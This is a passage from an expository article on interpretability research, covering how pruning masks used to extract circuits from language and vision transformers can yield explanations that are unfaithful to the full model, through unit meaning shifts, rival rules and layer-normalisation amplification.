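This still works because the values the circuit keeps are large for names and close to zero for other words. Suppose the value for "rita" is 1. The prompt "when rita went to the woods," has seven tokens, counting the comma, so equal attention gives an average of 1/7, or 0.14. If the full model put 90% of its attention on the name, it would get 0.9. Both numbers are positive, and a positive value is enough for the circuit to predict "she". But someone who studied the circuit would conclude that the model averages over the sentence, and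 would miss the step in which it finds the name.

Units can also change their meaning when the pruning removes others. Drori gives three examples:

- One unit is negative for women's names in the pruned model. In the original, it is positive for men's names.
- Another unit responds to the gender of the first person in the sentence and directly affects the choice of pronoun. In the original, its activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first person.
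- A third unit distinguishes questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

The first change could be fairly harmless. If the pruning removed an input that added 1 for every name, the unit's values of 1 for men's names and 0 for women's names would become 0 and −1, which still separates the two groups in the same direction. The other two changes are more serious, because the original unit lacks the information that the explanation attributes to it.

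Deleting units can change what the remaining units do, even without a learned mask. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, chosen by weight size. All 26 attention heads of the known indirect object identification (IOI) circuit remained, but the heads that normally promote the right name now promoted the wrong one, and accuracy fell to 17.7%.

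### Two rules with the same score

For the last test, Drori pruned a model on sentences about two people of different genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Two rules give the right pronoun in all of these sentences. One is to match the first person's gender, and the other is to choose the opposite of the second person's gender. The rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender.

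| Start of the sentence | Correct | Match the first person | Opposite of the second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when mia went to the shop, leo urged | her | her | her |
| when mia went to the shop, rita urged | her | her | him |

The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences, as a model following the second rule would.

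This resembles the problem with the carbon-counting model, which is indistinguishable from the nitro-finding model on short molecules. Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning data would presumably have ruled out the second rule here. But Drori knew in advance which sentences to check. For a less familiar task, a researcher may not know what is missing from the data, and 100 runs with the same settings can produce circuits that differ.

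### Zeros, averages and layer normalisation

Drori set dropped units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, so Drori's tests don't evaluate the original procedure exactly. Drori made the change because zeros usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. With averages, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would have needed about 100 units. One commenter on the post was surprised by the difference in size, having generally found the opposite. Drori later suggested that averages might have been more faithful.

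Setting units to their averages instead of zero wouldn't have prevented every failure. If a head's keys are all set to their average values, every token has the same key, so the head attends equally to all of them, as it does when the keys are zero.

Researchers also disagree about which replacement value makes for a stricter test. Yu, Niu and colleagues prefer zeros because an average or a borrowed activation may still carry information about the task. Others object that zeros put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Zeros may be a harsher test of a circuit somebody has already chosen, but Drori's experience suggests that pruning with zeros can lead to a circuit that benefits from this unusual state.

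Layer normalisation can also make a pruned model favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. It divides a token's vector by its overall size, so that the next layer receives vectors on a standard scale. If the full model's final vector has a size of 30, of which 3 points towards the right answer, rescaling the vector to a size of 10 reduces that part to 1. If pruning leaves a circuit whose final vector has a size of 2, of which 1 points towards the right answer, the same normalisation multiplies the vector by five and that part becomes 5. The part favouring the right answer is then five times as large as in the full model, although it was only a third as large before normalisation.

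Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, which in the example would make the circuit's part 0.33 instead of 5. The circuits became much larger, as expected if the pruning had been exploiting normalisation. With the divisor fixed, circuits from the larger model generalised better to same-gender sentences, but those from a smaller model generalised worse. Drori had tuned the settings only once for each model and task, so one lucky or unlucky choice might explain the difference.

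### Changing how the pruning works

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and that the results are little evidence of whether sparse training is promising. Later work supports this distinction. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies single weights instead of pruning for a task. A language model writes a short description of when a weight matters, and the method checks the description on new text from the whole training distribution. According to a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models were interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. Sparse training therefore seems to help, though most of the weights remain unexplained.

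A reply to Drori's post proposes a different way to choose what to drop. The usual procedure drops everything outside the circuit at once, so the effects of the dropped units can cancel, making those units appear irrelevant. Suppose a kept unit adds 1 to the margin between the right answer and the wrong one, and two other units add 5 and −5. The margin is 1 in the full model and still 1 if both of the others are dropped. But if only the unit that adds 5 is dropped, the margin is −4 and the answer is wrong.

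The proposal is to drop random subsets of the other units, or to let an adversary choose the subset that makes the loss as high as possible. If S is the circuit and A is a set of other units that the adversary leaves running, the pruning would minimise

the largest value of loss(S and A together) over all choices of A.

A prime implicant in a graph has to meet the same requirement, which the Extension Sufficiency Test checks by sampling. The adversary needs limits, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. The commenter's group limits it by making it choose one set for a whole batch of prompts. They use this method to split a network's weights into components, so we can still only conjecture that it would succeed on Drori's tests. The method also couldn't distinguish the two pronoun rules if the full model had units for both and the data contained no same-gender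 sentences.

Ranking units by importance leaves less room for this kind of search than training a mask does. Yan, Huang and colleagues (*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, 2026) rewrite each of a dense model's weight matrices as a product of two sparse ones, which creates new units with few connections. They rank these units by their estimated effect on the task and keep the top ones. On models with up to 27 billion parameters, they report separate results for keeping only the circuit and for removing it. They replace dropped units with averages, then repeat part of the evaluation with zeros, using the same ranking.

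However, in Gao and colleagues' experiments, trained masks produced much smaller circuits than a ranking by importance did at every target loss. Some of that advantage may come from the freedom that Drori's tests exposed.

A list of important units isn't a reliable standard either. Drori ablated units one at a time to find the 20 that mattered most, and each circuit contained few of them. But many of the missing units had activations that nobody could interpret, and Drori suspects these units only keep the network in its normal range, acting much like a constant.

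### Class circuits in a vision transformer

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) applies learned masks to transformers that classify images, with changes made in response to some of Drori's findings. A class circuit is a set of units that reproduces the model's decision about whether an image belongs to one class, such as American alligator. The main model has 74,160 units, and the method replaces each dropped unit's value with its average.

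Zhang trains the masks to match the model's own decisions, because masks trained on the correct labels can learn rules that the model doesn't use. To show this, Zhang trained masks to give images of one class the output for an unrelated class, a test much like Drori's nonsense task. The resulting circuits did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the units. With randomly assigned labels, accuracy was 52.5%, close to chance. So the pruning could build a circuit for a consistent false rule but couldn't memorise arbitrary answers.

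For layer normalisation, Zhang divides by the larger of the full model's value and the pruned model's, which prevents the amplification in the example above. Using only the full model's value made training unstable, and nine circuits ended up with no units.

The study mainly tested whether removing most of a trained model's weights makes its circuits simpler. Circuits in the pruned models contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But they contained slightly more units, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, than circuits in the dense model, which contained 15.0% of all units. The circuits had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. This is a good reason to report units as well as edges, though it doesn't contradict the results of Gao and colleagues, whose models were sparse during training.

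Zhang also tested the dense model's circuits in a way the masks were not trained for. The test removed 70% of the model's weights, then put back some of those inside the circuit for one class. Across 100 classes, this reversed 93% of the total drop in the log-probability of the correct class. Putting back the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%, and the best alternative way of choosing weights for a class reversed 65%. For American alligator, accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, then returned to 92%. The circuits therefore contain much of what each class depends on, even when the rest of the network is running.

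However, a person could not read these circuits as explanations. A typical circuit has about 11,000 units, and two runs of the same procedure can choose noticeably different units. Zhang also leaves one of Drori's problems open, since a circuit that matches the model's decisions on the available images may still generalise differently from the model.

### How far the parallel with input graphs goes

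In both settings, training rewards a small set that gives the right answer when everything else is missing, whether or not the full model relies on that set.

Unlike the subgraphs in self-explainable GNNs, these circuits come from masks fitted after training, as GNNExplainer's do. The language model that people use runs with all its units, so a perfect account of the pruned network can still be wrong about the full model.

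Label encoding in the strict sense also can't occur, because a mask that is the same for every prompt can't encode the answer to any particular one. But the mask can still contain information about the task as a whole. In Drori's nonsense test, the choice of units encoded a rule from the pruning data, that a woman's name should lead to "when".

Switching off a neuron in a language model doesn't change the prompt, so the correct answer stays the same, whereas deleting atoms from a molecule can change its correct label.

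What a unit in a language model represents depends on the inputs it receives from other units, so masking those units can change what it represents, whereas a carbon atom in a molecular graph is still carbon when the mask drops its neighbours. To interpret the circuit a mask keeps, a researcher therefore has to compare each unit's activations in the pruned network with those in the original.
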